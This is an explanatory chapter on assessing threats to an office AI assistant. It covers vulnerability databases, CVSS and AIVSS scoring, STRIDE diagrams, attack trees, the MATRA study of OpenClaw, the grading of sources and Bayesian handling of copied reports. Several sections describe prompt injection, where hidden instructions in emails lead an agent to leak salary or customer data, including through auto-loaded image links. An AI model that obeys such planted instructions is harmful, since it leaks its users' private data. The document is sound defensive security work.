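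The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) accepts a wider range of flaws than the CVE list but has far fewer entries. Contributors can submit security, ethics and performance flaws. In one entry, a model judges the mood of a neutral sentence about where a film was made, and its judgement changes when the country is India rather than Iraq. That flaw in training can harm people without any attacker, and it would not get a CVE number. In March 2026, Krawczyk and colleagues counted 40 vulnerabilities in AVID, all from 2022 and 2023, and 10 reports of specific cases, only two of them from 2025. An assessor can use these entries for ideas about what to check, but because there are so few, a product's absence from AVID is almost no evidence that it is free of flaws.

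| List | What one entry describes | How people make it | Best use for the office |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | A flaw in a particular product | Numbering authorities confirm and publish it | Checking installed software |
| CWE | A type of mistake | Editors and working groups | Naming the cause of a flaw |
| OWASP top tens | A broad kind of risk | Expert proposals and votes | A short first checklist |
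| NIST taxonomy | A kind of attack | Review of research | Precise terms; rarer attacks |
| AVID | A flaw or failure, including bias | Contributors' submissions | Ideas about harm without an attacker |

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) recommends checklists because they make assessors much less likely to overlook a risk, but warns that its own long catalogue is incomplete. The assessors could go through OWASP's ten categories in an hour and ask how each could occur in the office assistant. "Excessive agency" should lead them to the assistant's permission to email files to any address, which no public database of product flaws would list.

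### The dispute over severity scores

The standard measure of a flaw's severity is its score on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* explains that the score reflects factors such as how complex the attack is, what privileges it requires, and how much it damages confidentiality, integrity and availability.

The scores of the two prompt injection flaws described above depend on the version of CVSS. Under version 4.0, the flaw that revealed REMS's hidden prompt and the one in Reasonix both score 5.3. Under version 3.1, the REMS flaw scores 4.3 and the Reasonix flaw 6.3. Under version 2, the Reasonix flaw scores 7.5. An assessor who compares scores from different versions could rate the two flaws as equal or far apart. Many AI flaws have no score. Girnus and colleagues found scores for only 3,257 of their 6,086 CVEs.

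CVSS also fits AI systems badly in other ways. A hidden instruction may work once in ten attempts, but the score doesn't include a success rate. The harm also depends on each customer's settings, such as whether the assistant can send files. The provider may later change the model, which could make the flaw easier or harder to exploit. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) proposes scores that change over time and AI-specific measures of impact. Jackson and colleagues similarly criticise such frameworks for assuming human attackers whose abilities are fairly stable, and for not accounting for AI systems that act as attackers themselves.

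Defenders of CVSS can reply that it was never meant to measure risk on its own. Its optional settings let an organisation adjust a score to its own circumstances, which could include what the assistant is allowed to do. However, these settings don't capture the success rate, and many organisations skip the work they require.

The proposed AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), an OWASP project, accounts for an agent's features, such as its autonomy and access to tools. This would help to separate an assistant that summarises from one that sends files. But the usefulness of the scores depends heavily on how a new system combines the CVSS score with the new factors. For example, averaging a CVSS score of 9.8 with a score of 2 for the agent's features gives 5.9, so a critical flaw would look moderate just because the agent is simple. If the new factors can only raise the score, most flaws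 in powerful agents will score near 10 and the ranking will be of little use.

No published evidence seems to show whether AIVSS scores predict real attacks or damage better than CVSS scores do. The 2015 Twitter study found that CVSS severity scores alone predicted exploitation poorly. An AI-specific score could also count permissions twice if assessors have already used them to rate impact.

Instead of giving the office assistant a score, the assessors can record the facts behind it. For example, they might write that the assistant followed a hidden instruction in 3 of 20 tests on a named model version, while it had permission to send files outside the company. They can repeat that test after an update, and a manager can see which permission to question.

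## Deriving weaknesses from the design of the system

Public lists of weaknesses can't cover this office's combination of mailbox, shared folders and permissions, because nobody else has quite the same one. The assessors have to find its weaknesses from the design. They draw how data moves through the assistant, look for places where something could go wrong, and work out which faults an attacker would need to combine.

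### Drawing the data flows

A data flow diagram shows the people and systems outside the assessors' control, the programs that process data, the places that store it, and the flows between them. The assessors then mark the trust boundaries, the points where data passes between parts that deserve different levels of trust. For the office assistant, the main flows might look like this.

| Flow | What moves | Does trust change? |
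|---|---|---|
| Outsider to mailbox | Email text and attachments | Yes, a stranger's text enters the company |
| Mailbox to prompt | The same text, next to the employee's instructions | Yes, the text can now work as a command |
| Shared folders to prompt | Company files, including the salary list | Partly, because many people can write to the folders |
| Employee to prompt | Requests | No, unless someone else is using her account |
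| Prompt to the provider's model | All of the above | Yes, the data leaves the company's computers |
| Model's answer to the email tool | A recipient, a message and attachments | Yes, text becomes an action |
| Email tool to outside recipient | Messages and files | Yes, data leaves the company |

The second row is easy to leave out because an assessor used to ordinary software will probably draw one boundary around the company's network, which contains both the mailbox and the assistant.

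The assessors also write down their assumptions, such as "only the administrator can install add-ons". If an assumption proves false, they have to reconsider the threats they ruled out because of it.

### Six questions at each crossing

STRIDE is Microsoft's list of six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (being able to deny an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining unauthorised rights). The assessors go through all six at each boundary. For the flow from the mailbox to the prompt, they might write the following:

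| Question | Candidate weakness |
|---|---|
| Spoofing: could the text pass for someone else's? | The model may take a line in an email for the employee's own request |
| Tampering: could someone alter what the assistant produces? | Hidden text can change the morning summary |
| Repudiation: could someone deny what happened? | The log shows that the assistant sent a file but not which email led to it |
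| Information disclosure: could data reach the wrong person? | A stranger's text and the salary list can be in the same prompt |
| Denial of service: could someone stop it working? | One email with enormous attachments can use up the day's processing allowance |
| Elevation of privilege: could someone gain rights? | A stranger's text can make use of the employee's permissions |

Asking the same questions about the flow from the model's answer to the email tool shows that nobody has to approve a message and that the tool accepts any address. This is the most important weakness in this office. Each entry in the list of weaknesses should name the flow, a threat source from the threat statement and a way to check for the weakness. The assessors can drop an entry if they can't think of anyone who could exploit or trigger the weakness.

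Checking only the boundaries is a shortcut. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen describe the fuller version in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*. Analysts visit every element of the diagram and use a chart that lists which threats to consider: all six for a process, three for a data store or a data flow, and two for an outside person or system. The number of questions grows quickly. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* examines a small company's system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports. It has 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 outside entities, so the chart would produce 166 questions. The study covered only the processes that use a language model and the flows in and out of them.

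### What STRIDE misses in a learned model

A reviewer who suspects a fault in ordinary software can read the rule a programmer wrote. In *Threat Modeling for AI*, Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) point out that an AI model's rules come from data instead of a programmer, so they are hard to explain or check. Assessors using STRIDE can write "the model may obey a hidden line", but the diagram doesn't show whether it obeys one time in two or one in a thousand.

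The diagram also leaves out the model's training. Someone who tampered with the training data years ago can influence the model, and through it every answer, without touching any flow in the office. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, all at Intel, address this by listing eight types of AI asset, including inputs, outputs, datasets and model parameters, and tracing how control over one gives weaker control over the next. They also describe an attacker's ability to read or change an asset in degrees, rather than as a yes or no. The outsider, for example, can change her own email however she likes, but this only lets her *contribute* to the prompt, since she can't read or rewrite the rest of it.

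STRIDE's categories also describe what attackers do. If the assistant summarises a contract incorrectly and the employee misinforms a client as a result, nobody has spoofed or tampered with anything. An assessor could stretch "tampering" to cover the incorrect summary, but she would have to think of the case first.

*LLM in the Middle* (2025) keeps the six categories but reinterprets each one for language models, and it rates severity separately for each scenario. For example, wasting the model's processing capacity scores higher where the attacker needs no special privileges. Methods designed for AI also have gaps. On the email-reporting system, the three that *Emerging Challenges* compares gave limited help with supply chains and with security problems that involve people, such as staff who rely too much on the output.

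### Attack trees and their arithmetic

Most candidate weaknesses do harm only in combination. An attack tree shows the combinations, with the attacker's goal at the root and the ways to reach it as branches. If an attacker needs every step on a branch, the assessors multiply the steps' chances of success. If any one of several branches is enough, they calculate the chance that all of them fail and subtract it from 1.

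Suppose an outsider wants the salary list and tries each of two routes once. The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the steps are independent.

- **Path A, a hostile email:** the text reaches the assistant (0.9), the assistant obeys it (0.1), and there is an open channel for sending the file out (0.5). The chance is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 4.5%.
- **Path B, a malicious add-on:** someone installs it (0.05), and nobody notices before it copies the list over its own connection (0.6). The chance is 0.05 × 0.6 = 3%.
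- **Either path:** 1 − (0.955 × 0.97) = about 7.4%.

If the administrator closes the outbound channel, path A fails and only the 3% from path B remains.

The channel is either open or closed, and the assessors use 0.5 only because they haven't checked which. If they ask the administrator and find that it is open, the total rises to 11.7%. The 0.1, by contrast, describes how the model behaves, and no setting will guarantee that it is 0.

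The result also depends heavily on the number of attempts. If the outsider sends ten emails and each has the same independent chance of arriving and working, the probability of path A rises from 4.5% to about 31%. In practice the attempts are correlated, because a model that ignores one wording will probably ignore similar ones. An attacker who varies her wording widely gets closer to 31%.

The tree is probably most useful for comparing changes. Halving the chance that the assistant obeys would only reduce the total to 5.2%, so on these numbers the outbound channel matters more than the model's behaviour. The comparison depends on the tree containing every important path. If the assistant's chat window automatically loads images from the web, as in the EchoLeak case, data can still leave that way after the email channel is closed, so path A stays open.

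### MATRA's assessment of OpenClaw

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) ran into this problem when assessing a similar agent. The paper adapts NIST's 2012 guide for use with AI agents and tries the method on OpenClaw, the open-source personal assistant. In its hypothetical example, a developer who runs an online booking platform alone gives OpenClaw instructions through the messaging app Telegram and lets it answer customers' emails. OpenClaw can also run commands on his computer and query the live customer database.

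The method has four stages:

1. **System analysis.** The assessor draws a data flow diagram and lists the assets. OpenClaw has seven: passwords and keys, messaging accounts, work files, the agent's memory, the agent itself, the database and the platform's customers.
2. **Impact assessment.** The assessor keeps only threat sources with a credible motive and a way in, except that accidents need no motive. Here they are a malicious customer, a competitor, an opportunistic outsider and accidents. The system's owner then rates the harm to the business if each asset lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability. This gave nine scenarios, eight of them with high impact. The exception was tampering with the agent's long-term memory, which rated moderate.
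3. **Attack trees.** Each scenario becomes the root of a tree. Below it are the objectives an attacker must achieve, the techniques for each objective, and the specific routes in this system. The assessor takes techniques from public catalogues such as MITRE's and OWASP's.
4. **Risk ratings.** For each route, the assessor compares the attacker's capability with the skill required, then judges how likely the route is to work against existing defences. The easiest route sets the rating for its objective. Because the attacker needs every objective, the hardest objective sets the likelihood for the scenario. A table combines likelihood and impact into a score from 1 to 9.

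In the main example, a malicious customer sends a support email with hidden instructions in an attachment. She has to both make the agent follow her instructions and get other customers' records out. Van hamme and colleagues rate this scenario and two others with and without defences.

| Scenario | Threat source | Default score | Score with a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' records leak | Malicious customer | 9 (very high) | 9 with a sandbox; 3 (moderate) with restricted recipients and cleaned-up links |
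| Heavy queries stop the booking platform | Competitor | 9 (very high) | 3 (moderate) with limits on queries |
| The agent corrupts booking records | Accident | 6 (high) | 3 (moderate) with read-only access to the database |

The sandbox, a container without network access, failed to lower the first score because only some of the tools ran inside it. It stopped the agent from sending data with a command, but the messaging tool ran outside it and could still send email. The agent could also put customers' data into the web address of an image, which Telegram would fetch automatically. An assessor who had drawn these three routes as a single "outbound channel" would have marked it closed.

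Nothing in the assessment lowered the rating for the first objective, getting the agent to follow instructions in the email, because the agent has to read customers' emails to do its job. The paper therefore recommends limiting what an agent can do after it obeys a hostile instruction.

The accident can happen without a hostile email. The developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings more than 90 days old, and the agent writes a valid database command that leaves out the word "unpaid". The command cancels paid bookings too, and the payment software starts sending refunds. This is a useful model for the last row of the office's threat statement, which covers the assistant itself.

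The scores are less certain than they look in the table, because Van hamme and colleagues ran none of these attacks and based every rating on judgement. The score of 3 in the first row depends on how hard they thought it was to get the data out. If an assessor judged that step easy even for an unskilled customer, the score with both defences would be 6 under the method's tables. The accident's scores are also debatable. The impact table rates accidental damage to the database as moderate, but the scenario uses the highest rating from any source, which comes from deliberate attacks. With a moderate impact, the scores would be 4 without the defence and 2 with it.

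The rule for combining ratings can also hide risk. If an attacker has ten independent routes, each with a 5% chance of working, the easiest one still has a 5% chance, but the chance that at least one works is 40%. The paper acknowledges this and advises assessors to consider all the routes together as well as the easiest one. It also acknowledges that a tree can contain only what the analyst knows about or the catalogues list, and that nobody has yet tried the method on several agents working together.

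### ThreatFinderAI, an earlier tool

Software can do some of the searching. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) introduced ThreatFinderAI, an early attempt at this. The user draws the system with 72 ready-made symbols for AI assets, such as a training dataset or a prompt. The tool searches MITRE ATLAS and catalogues from OWASP and the EU's cybersecurity agency for threats that match these assets, and the user decides which ones apply.

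To evaluate the tool, four experts made a threat model of a real healthcare data platform by hand and found 44 threats. Seven people without cybersecurity knowledge then used the tool to model the same platform. According to the experts, four of the seven (two data scientists, a software graduate and a pharmacist) found all the relevant threats. The paper's summary states that "participants" identified all potential threats, but this was true of only those four.

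The participants also had an easier task than the experts because ThreatFinderAI already contained 96 threats, including all 44 from the experts' list. Participants only had to recognise threats rather than think of them. The experiment can't show what happens when a threat is missing from the catalogues. Von der Assen and colleagues don't report how many irrelevant threats participants included, although they note that users still had to discard some.

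In a second trial, a law firm considered using a language model to draft objection letters. The tool identified ten assets, and narrowing the analysis to the confidentiality of customer data left six threats. The firm's architect cut these to three, including personal data leaking through the prompt. The list is manageable and would suit the office assistant fairly well. The tool also simulated financial losses from the firm's estimates, but the results were less convincing. The firm estimated that losing customers could cost it up to 500,000 Swiss francs each time, and that this could happen up to five times in ten years. The simulation's pessimistic figure was about 2.7 million francs, which is more than the 2.5 million that five losses at the maximum would total.

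### How complete the lists are

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen tested whether a finished STRIDE table covers every threat. They asked 57 master's students in computer science to analyse a newspaper publisher's system in teams. They then worked out which threats in STRIDE's reference catalogue applied to the system and marked each team's list against them.

In the first two years of the study, teams missed 64% of the applicable threats on average, and 19% of the threats they listed were wrong. In the third year, with a version of the system that had some security built in, they missed 69%, and 24% of those they listed were wrong. Teams differed widely, with one finding 53 threats and missing 2, and another finding 8 and missing 52. Teams that spent longer did not find more threats. The students rated the steps as easy or of normal difficulty, and the researchers suspected that they did not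 know how much they had missed.

The true share of missed threats could be higher, because a threat that was also missing from the catalogue didn't count as missed. This matters a lot for AI, since the catalogue predates language models. A team could have found every threat in it without identifying hidden instructions as a threat.

Later experiments compared the version of STRIDE that examines a system element by element with one that examines interactions between elements. *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared* (Tuma and Scandariato, 2018) reports the first experiment, and *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) repeats it with other students and a home monitoring system.

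| Study | Students | Threats wrongly listed | Threats missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scandariato and colleagues, years 1 and 2 | 41 | 19% | 64% |
| Scandariato and colleagues, year 3 | 16 | 24% | 69% |
| Tuma and Scandariato | 110 | 38% by element, 42% by interaction | Differed significantly between versions |
| Mbaka and Tuma | 45 | 60% by element, 57% by interaction | Not measured |

The error rate in the last row is high partly because the students mostly worked in pairs instead of larger teams and had about two hours instead of four. One pair submitted 70 threats, 63 of them wrong, often because they hadn't written a description. The range from 19% to 60% therefore reflects time, training and marking more than STRIDE itself.

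All of these people were students, and professionals may do better. There is less evidence from industry, and it mostly concerns which threats people find. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) is a case study in which practitioners who considered risk from the start found twice as many high-priority threats as those who left it until the end. The second group found more medium- and low-priority threats and finished sooner. The first result gives some support to methods like MATRA that begin with the worst outcomes, although the study found no difference in overall productivity.

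More detailed diagrams may also help. Tuma (2021), in *Efficiency and Automation in Threat Analysis of Software Systems*, reports that automated checks can reduce the number of overlooked flaws if the diagram also records data types and existing security measures. A simpler option for the office is to have two people list flaws separately and then compare their lists. If the lists have little in common, both are probably missing a lot.

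### Lists drafted by language models

An assessor can now paste a system description into a chatbot and get a long list of threats in under a minute. The studies from 2025 and 2026 measure different things, and few measure how many threats such a list misses.

In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025), five models sorted threats to 5G mobile networks into STRIDE categories. The best accuracy was 72%. Three models, including GPT-4o, made fewer false assignments but missed more correct ones, and the other two did the reverse. All five are well out of date. The task was also easier than drafting a list of threats, because the researchers supplied them. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of task to compare general models with ones trained further on security and telecommunications text. It covers only six threats, so it can't show much about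 a whole system, but it repeats the task to see how much the answers vary. An assessor could likewise ask a model for a list of threats five times and review every threat that appears in any of the lists.

Other researchers have AI models write the threats. *AegisShield* (2025) scores a tool's threats by how similar their wording is to threats that experts listed in published case studies. This shows whether a tool can reproduce what an expert wrote, but a real threat that the expert overlooked would get a low score, just as an invented one would.

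*ThreatForest* (2026) uses several language models to draft attack trees from a program's code. To limit invented threats, the system ties the analysis to evidence in the code, rejects any step that mentions a nonexistent component, and has a human expert review the threats. A panel of language models scored the results, and the paper acknowledges that these models may share blind spots with the ones that wrote the trees. The paper doesn't measure how often the system invents threats.

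A better test needs a system whose flaws are already known. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) uses two applications built with deliberate flaws, AzureGoat and VulnBank. It counts how many of the flaws appear in the threat lists from Microsoft's conventional tool and from ThreMoLIA, which uses a language model. This avoids treating one expert's opinion as the right answer. However, people plant flaws they already know about. A model's training data may also include text about a public practice application, which would make the model look better than it would on a private system.

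No published figure seems to exist for the share of threats that a language model misses when it analyses a working office agent. Until one does, the assessors can use a model's draft as an extra list to compare with their own. The draft costs almost nothing to generate, and they can check each entry against the diagram. They should make their own list first, because people who start with a fluent draft may stop looking for more threats once they have corrected it.

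### What testing adds

So far the assessors have only candidate weaknesses. A test can show that a weakness is real and replace an invented number in the attack tree with a measured one. If the assistant obeys a hidden line in 2 of 20 test emails, the estimate is 10%, the same as the figure in path A. With only 20 tests, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%, which would put the estimate for path A between roughly 0.6% and 14%.

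A successful attack in a test proves that the weakness exists in that version of the system, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that the weakness is absent. If the assistant ignores all 20 emails, the same reasoning as for a clean attack record gives a 95% upper bound of about 14% on the chance that it obeys one. At that rate, an outsider who sent ten such emails would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts were independent. The bound applies only to emails like the ones tested, and a real attacker can change her wording after each failure, possibly for months.

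A test can also fail for reasons unrelated to the model's resistance. In nearly half of the runs in the 2026 study of planted text, the agent never read the text, so the assessors should check the log to confirm that each test email reached the prompt. The test copy may also have different permissions from the live assistant or run on an older model.

Permissions are easier to test than behaviour. If the mail server has a rule against sending attachments outside the company, one blocked message is good evidence that the rule works for that route, because the server applies it the same way every time. The assessors still need to try other routes, such as a link to a shared file or an image that loads automatically. These checks take minutes and the results hold until someone changes a setting, so it makes sense to do them before spending days on the wording of hostile emails.

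Tests based only on the threat list will miss any threat that isn't on it. If the list leaves out calendar invitations, for example, no one will test the assistant with a hostile one. The assessors should set aside some of the testing time for a tester who hasn't seen the list and can attack the assistant however she likes. Any weakness she finds that isn't on the list shows the assessors which part of their diagram to redraw.

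## Grading the inputs and combining them

By this stage the assessors have a diagram, test results, survey answers, forum posts, news stories and entries from several public lists. Some of these contradict each other, and others match because one was copied from another. The assessors must decide how much to trust each item before adding it to the threat statement or the list of weaknesses.

The claim itself needs assessing as well as its source, because a careful security company can pass on a false rumour and an anonymous forum user can be right.

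### The Admiralty code

Intelligence officers give each report two grades, a letter for the source and a number for the claim. This system, the Admiralty code, probably began in British naval intelligence around the Second World War, and NATO countries still use it. The tables condense NATO's January 2003 definitions, which Dragos posted on an online forum.

| Source | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
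| A | Completely reliable | Tried and trusted |
| B | Usually reliable | Successful in the past, but with some doubt in a particular case |
| C | Fairly reliable | Used occasionally, and deserves some confidence |
| D | Not usually reliable | Wrong more often than not |
| E | Unreliable | Has proved unworthy of any confidence |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | Not used before |

| Claim | Label | Meaning |
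|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirmed by other sources | Certainly comes from a different source than the existing information |
| 2 | Probably true | Earlier reports make it likely enough, but the sources may not be independent |
| 3 | Possibly true | Too little confirmation, but no conflict with the target's known behaviour |
| 4 | Doubtful | Tends to conflict with known behaviour |
| 5 | Improbable | Contradicts earlier reports, or conflicts sharply with known behaviour |
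| 6 | Truth cannot be judged | Nothing to compare it with |

Officers must assign the two grades independently. A probably true claim from a usually reliable source gets B2, and a claim from the same source that nobody can assess gets B6.

F and 6 come last on their scales but are not the lowest grades. *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) reproduces a US Army version of the source scale, in which F means only that the source has no reporting history. A stranger who reports a flaw in the company's assistant therefore starts at F, not E.

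One report can also need several claim grades. According to *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024), official doctrine has officers separate facts from interpretations. If a security company reports that twelve accounts sent hidden instructions to office assistants and that a foreign government was behind them, the count might be graded 2 and the attribution only 3.

The claim scale has a drawback for AI because grades 3 to 5 compare a claim with the target's past behaviour. That makes sense for an army unit that moves in regular patterns, but attackers change their methods often, so the first report of a new method will tend to look doubtful just because it is new. The assessors should give such a report a 6 unless they have evidence against it.

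### Whether people can keep the grades apart

In *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, Samet (1975) tested how 37 US Army captains near the end of an intelligence course understood the two scales. Only about a quarter treated them as independent. The others expected a reliable source's claim to have a high grade, even though they had the manual's instructions in front of them. Each officer converted grades into probabilities fairly consistently, but the officers differed widely from one another. A manager who reads "B2" may therefore have a very different probability in mind from the assessor who wrote it.

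Samet also describes an earlier field exercise in which 87% of the graded reports had matching grades, such as A1 or C3, and 74% had the single grade B2. Matching grades aren't always a mistake, because good sources tend to report true things, but a grade given to nearly three quarters of reports does little to separate them. In a follow-up, officers on a course disagreed with the school's answer on about 15% of the source grades and 49% of the claim grades. A flow diagram for guiding the decision made no difference.

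Samet suggests replacing both grades with one number, the probability that the report is true given everything known, including the source's record. This would make reports easier to combine. However, if a source later turned out to be dishonest, nobody could tell how much each probability had depended on trusting it. The office would do better to keep both grades and have one assessor grade the source without reading the claim, and another grade the claim without seeing the source's name.

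### NIST's relevance scale

NIST's 2012 guide has a scale for threat events rather than reports. The scale measures how relevant an event is to the organisation, based mostly on who has seen or described it. The guide applies each value to a "threat event or TTP" (tactics, techniques and procedures).

| Value | NIST's wording | Example for the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | "has been seen by the organization" | The office finds a hostile email in its own mailbox |
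| Expected | "has been seen by the organization's peers or partners" | A supplier with the same assistant finds one |
| Anticipated | "has been reported by a trusted source" | A government agency reports such emails elsewhere |
| Predicted | "has been predicted by a trusted source" | The same agency expects attackers to try calendar invitations next |
| Possible | "has been described by a somewhat credible source" | A trade website describes the trick |
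| N/A | "is not currently applicable" | Theft of the model's weights, which the office doesn't hold |

Assessors can easily mistake relevance for likelihood. A hostile email that the office saw once would still count as Confirmed even if its trick no longer works, while an attack that a trusted source expects next week would count only as Predicted. Evidence about AI systems goes out of date quickly, so the assessors should write a date beside each value.

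The scale also mixes the quality of the source with the kind of evidence, while the Admiralty code keeps them separate. For example, none of the scale's values fits an attack that a somewhat credible source has only predicted. NIST offers the values as examples, so an organisation can add its own.

Test results don't fit the scale well. If the assessors get the assistant to follow a hidden line, the organisation has literally "seen" the technique, so every successful test attack would be graded Confirmed. It makes more sense to reserve that value for attacks by real threat sources and to record a successful test as evidence of a weakness.

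An organisation's attitude to risk determines how far down the scale it goes. According to NIST, cautious organisations consider a wider range of values, and those that tolerate more risk are more likely to want substantive evidence before they take an event seriously. A law firm might examine everything down to Possible, while a small design studio might stop at Anticipated. NIST's template also records where the information about each event came from, so someone who disagrees with a value can check the source.

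### Three reports or one

Suppose three newsletters report that criminals have attacked this assistant through calendar invitations. Bayes' rule shows how much the assessors' belief should change, and it is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 10% equals odds of 1 to 9, because the claim is true in one case for every nine in which it is false.

The assessors begin with the odds they would have given the claim before reading the newsletters. For each report, they then estimate a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the report if the claim is true divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. If a newsletter would run such a story 60% of the time when the claim is true and 20% of the time when it is false, the ratio is 3. They multiply the starting odds by the ratio to get the new odds.

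When there are several reports, the assessors can multiply by all the ratios only if the reports are independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, the appearance of one report doesn't make the others more or less likely. Copying breaks this condition. If the second newsletter reprints whatever the first one runs, then once the first has run the story, the second will carry it whether or not it is true, so the second report has a ratio of 1 and adds no evidence.

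| How the three reports arose | Calculation | New odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three independent | 1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Two independent, one copy | 1/9 × 3 × 3 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| One original, two copies | 1/9 × 3 | 1 to 3 | 25% |

The error grows with the number of copies. Treating ten newsletters as independent would give a probability above 99.9%, but if nine of them copied the first, the probability should still be 25%.

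Many real cases fall between copying and independence. Suppose the second newsletter takes the story from the first but calls the company before printing it. It might then print 90% of true stories and 60% of false ones. That is a ratio of 1.5, which would raise the probability from 25% to 33%. Reports can also depend on each other without copying. Two security companies that scan the same files with the same software will raise the same false alarms.

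A likelihood ratio differs from a reliability grade. Suppose a vendor warns about every new trick, whether or not anyone is using it. If attackers do use most of the tricks, most of the warnings will be true and the vendor could get a B. But it would have issued each warning either way, so the ratio is 1 and the warning gives no reason to change the odds.

These ratios are guesses, and multiplying them compounds the errors. If the ratio for each independent report were 2 instead of 3, the answer would fall from 75% to 47%, and if it were 5, the answer would rise to 93%. With a ratio of 3 but starting odds of 1 to 99, three independent reports would give only 21%. The assessors should try several values and report the range, but even with rough numbers they can tell whether it is worth finding out who copied whom.

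### How AI threat lists repeat one another

One observation can become several documents, as a report in the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) shows. It describes a model whose output for a neutral phrase about a film's location changes with the country named. Someone pointed out this bias on Twitter on 19 March 2022, and the model's documentation on Hugging Face then listed it. AVID's report, published in 2025, refers to the tweet and links to the documentation. In March 2026, Krawczyk and colleagues reproduced the report as an example in their review of AI threat sources.

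An assessor who looked up this model could find all four and think that four publishers had confirmed the flaw over four years. If she started from odds of 1 to 9 and treated each as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, she would reach 90%. Because three of the four are copies of one observation, she should apply the ratio only once, which gives 25%. The correct figure may be somewhat higher, because whoever updated the documentation may have retested the phrase first. The AVID report's number begins with 2025, which makes the 2022 observation look recent. She can avoid the calculation by testing the phrase on the model herself.

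Attack counts are repeated from one document to the next in the same way. Krawczyk and colleagues cite Tidjon and Khomh's 89 attack scenarios in their introduction. They later name ATLAS and the AI Incident Database as the best sources, and these two collections supplied most of the 89 scenarios. Together, the four documents provide two collections and 14 academic papers as evidence, but no separate count of attacks.

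Mistakes make copying easier to detect. Because the 89 includes duplicates, anyone who gives that exact number almost certainly got it from that study. The assessors can look for other shared mistakes, such as a misspelt name or a wrong date. They should also follow the references back to the earliest document and grade that one.

Threat modelling software also repeats material from other sources. If a threat in ThreatFinderAI's output also appears in ATLAS, for example, the match is not further evidence for the threat, because ATLAS is one of the catalogues the tool searches.

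### The verdict on ATLAS and the AI Incident Database

Krawczyk and colleagues, who work for the telecommunications company Orange, asked which sources could support a knowledge base on attacks against AI, and how reliable those sources are. They conclude that ATLAS and the AI Incident Database are "the most mature and reliable". They think that AVID is promising but needs more contributors, that collections of malicious model files cover very few cases, and that many specialised datasets have quality problems. Overall, they describe the sources as incomplete.

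Their evidence comes from a literature review, for which they searched Google Scholar and Scopus with six phrases, such as "AI incidents" and "AI vulnerabilities", and followed up references. They support ATLAS because it describes attackers' methods in a structured form and companies can feed it into their existing threat monitoring. They also support the AI Incident Database, citing its size, its search functions and its basic fields, which they describe as "reliably populated" in nearly all records.

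A filled-in field can still be wrong, and the review doesn't check a sample of entries against court records, company statements or any other independent evidence. It also doesn't define reliability. Most of its reasons concern whether the collections are large, well organised and easy to use, so they support calling the collections "mature" much better than calling them "reliable".

The review's verdict is also open to more specific objections. None of the AI Incident Database's best-kept fields shows whether there was an attacker, which is what a threat modeller most needs to know. ATLAS mixes exercises with real attacks, although its maturity labels now help to separate them. The review also repeats the count of 89 without mentioning the problems with it, which suggests that it was written without checking how other researchers had used these two collections. The verdict doesn't mention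 CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, which has a stricter standard of evidence than either collection.

The verdict is still reasonable advice on where to start. Both collections are much larger than AVID, and the AI Incident Database keeps the reports behind its incidents, so an assessor can trace a case back to whoever first described it. She should then grade that source. An ATLAS case study by Microsoft's own testers and one by a company that sells AI security should each get their own letter grade, even though MITRE publishes both.

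### Which input answers which question

The grades below are judgements about how well each input answers each of four questions for an office like this one, since a source can be excellent on one question and useless on another.

| Input | Who might attack? | How likely is it? | How severe would it be? | Does this assistant have the weakness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The office's own logs | Fair: may show a sender | Poor: too short a record | Good: show what left the company | Fair: a leak proves it, but silence doesn't disprove it |
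| Public attack records | Fair: describe some attackers | Poor: most attacks go unreported | Fair: show harm to other victims | Poor: other models and permissions |
| Reports from AI laboratories and vendors | Good: investigators see attackers at work | Poor: authors select the cases | Poor: may never learn what victims lost | Poor: mostly AI as a tool |
| Press coverage | Fair: sometimes names suspects | Poor: editors prefer novelty and fame | Fair: describes consequences | Poor: few technical details |
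| Online discussion | Poor: anonymous authors | Poor: reflects hobbyists, and may be planted | Poor: victims seldom post | Poor: offers tricks to test, not proof |
| Surveys and workshops | Fair: reveal grudges and misuse by insiders | Poor: worry isn't a measure of frequency | Good: affected people explain the harm | Poor: few people notice hidden faults |
| Lists of known weaknesses | None: describe flaws, not people | Poor: forecasts cover only flaws with CVE numbers | Poor: scores ignore this office's files | Fair: good for installed software only |
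| Design analysis | Poor: shows access, not motive | Poor: relies on guessed numbers | Fair: shows which files could leave | Fair: produces candidates |
| Tests | None: testers aren't attackers | Fair: measure success, not attempts | Fair: show what an attack can reach | Good: a success proves it for that version |

None of the inputs is a good guide to likelihood. To estimate it, the office would need to know how many attacks to expect and what share would succeed, and tests help only with the share. Combining several poor inputs doesn't solve the problem, because public records, press coverage and online discussion often describe the same few cases.

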